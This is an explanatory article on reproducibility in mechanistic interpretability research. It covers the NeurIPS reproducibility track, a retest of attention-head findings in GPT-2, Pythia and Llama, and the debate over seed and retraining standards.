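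The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made it an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the challenge's organisers have gradually tried to increase the rewards for reproducing results, because the field usually judges work by its novelty, which puts reproductions at a disadvantage. The organisers consider a careful failure to reproduce a result as valuable as a confirmation.

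NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires papers to be accepted by the journal TMLR by 30 September 2026. The organisers then check only that they fit the track. Decisions were due on 7 October, and researchers will present the papers in Sydney between 6 and 13 December.

The track covers claims published in leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards. Read strictly, this rule excludes retests of the IOI, greater-than and modular addition findings, which are among the most studied in interpretability and date from 2022 or 2023.

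The track also covers all of machine learning, so it may include little work on circuits. In May, a weekly digest from TMLR (2026) announced two new reproducibility certifications, one for a study of reinforcement learning and the other for a study of planning in physical environments. One week is a tiny sample, but a full list of certified papers would show how many are on interpretability.

### What one retest found

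In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) retested a 2024 finding by Ortu and colleagues about what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple" by recalling the fact or "Google" by copying from the prompt.

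Ortu and colleagues concluded that a few specialised attention heads largely determine the outcome in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and the retest confirmed this in both. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

Those two heads are 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which attend to a name and make the model less likely to predict it. Making them attend more strongly to "Google" should therefore suppress "Google", and it did. Two teams studying different tasks in GPT-2 small reached matching accounts of what these heads do.

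In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads for this task, but the method may also have missed the important ones. It derives a prediction from each layer's activity, which other research suggests is unreliable in larger models. Jacopin's failed searches for rhyme plans may similarly have missed plans that were there.

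The retest's clearest discoveries were about the original experiment:

- **The model's knowledge.** Ortu and colleagues said they had kept only prompts where the model knew the true answer. GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts.
- **The topics.** More than half the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". After the boost to the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three subject categories.
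- **The wording.** When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads. They used a somewhat different set of prompts for this test, but the effect is about as large as that of the boost.

A team that had started with Llama might have blamed the weak result on the new model and missed these problems. The project took about 98 hours on one processor, including failed runs. It used only one copy of each model, so it did not measure variation between seeds.

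### Objections and adoption

One objection to the stricter standards is their cost, which depends on the size of the network. Retraining GPT-2 small 59 times would cost less than $1,000 in processor time, whereas training a single copy of a modern 8-billion-weight model costs over $1 million. If reviewers required retrained copies for every paper, most universities would have to leave circuit research on large models to the companies that train them.

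Reviewers could ask only for evidence that matches the claim, so that a team with one large model could still publish a finding about that model. Groups with little money can use the released sets of network copies, though these cover only small networks.

Superficial compliance is hard to prevent. If a rule requires results over five seeds but doesn't specify training seeds, researchers could comply by rerunning their search five times on one network. They could also describe the mechanism so loosely that any network would pass. A better rule would require them to report whether the weights differed between runs and to fix their criteria before testing the second network. Reviewers would still have to judge whether those criteria were strict enough.

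There is little evidence that researchers have widely adopted any of these standards, though nobody appears to have measured adoption. Some studies follow parts of them. Nanda and colleagues included four retrained copies of their network in 2023, before most of these proposals existed. Seth and colleagues reported in 2026 how much CircuitKIT's circuits overlapped between samples of sentences, but they used three samples, while Méloux and colleagues recommend 100.
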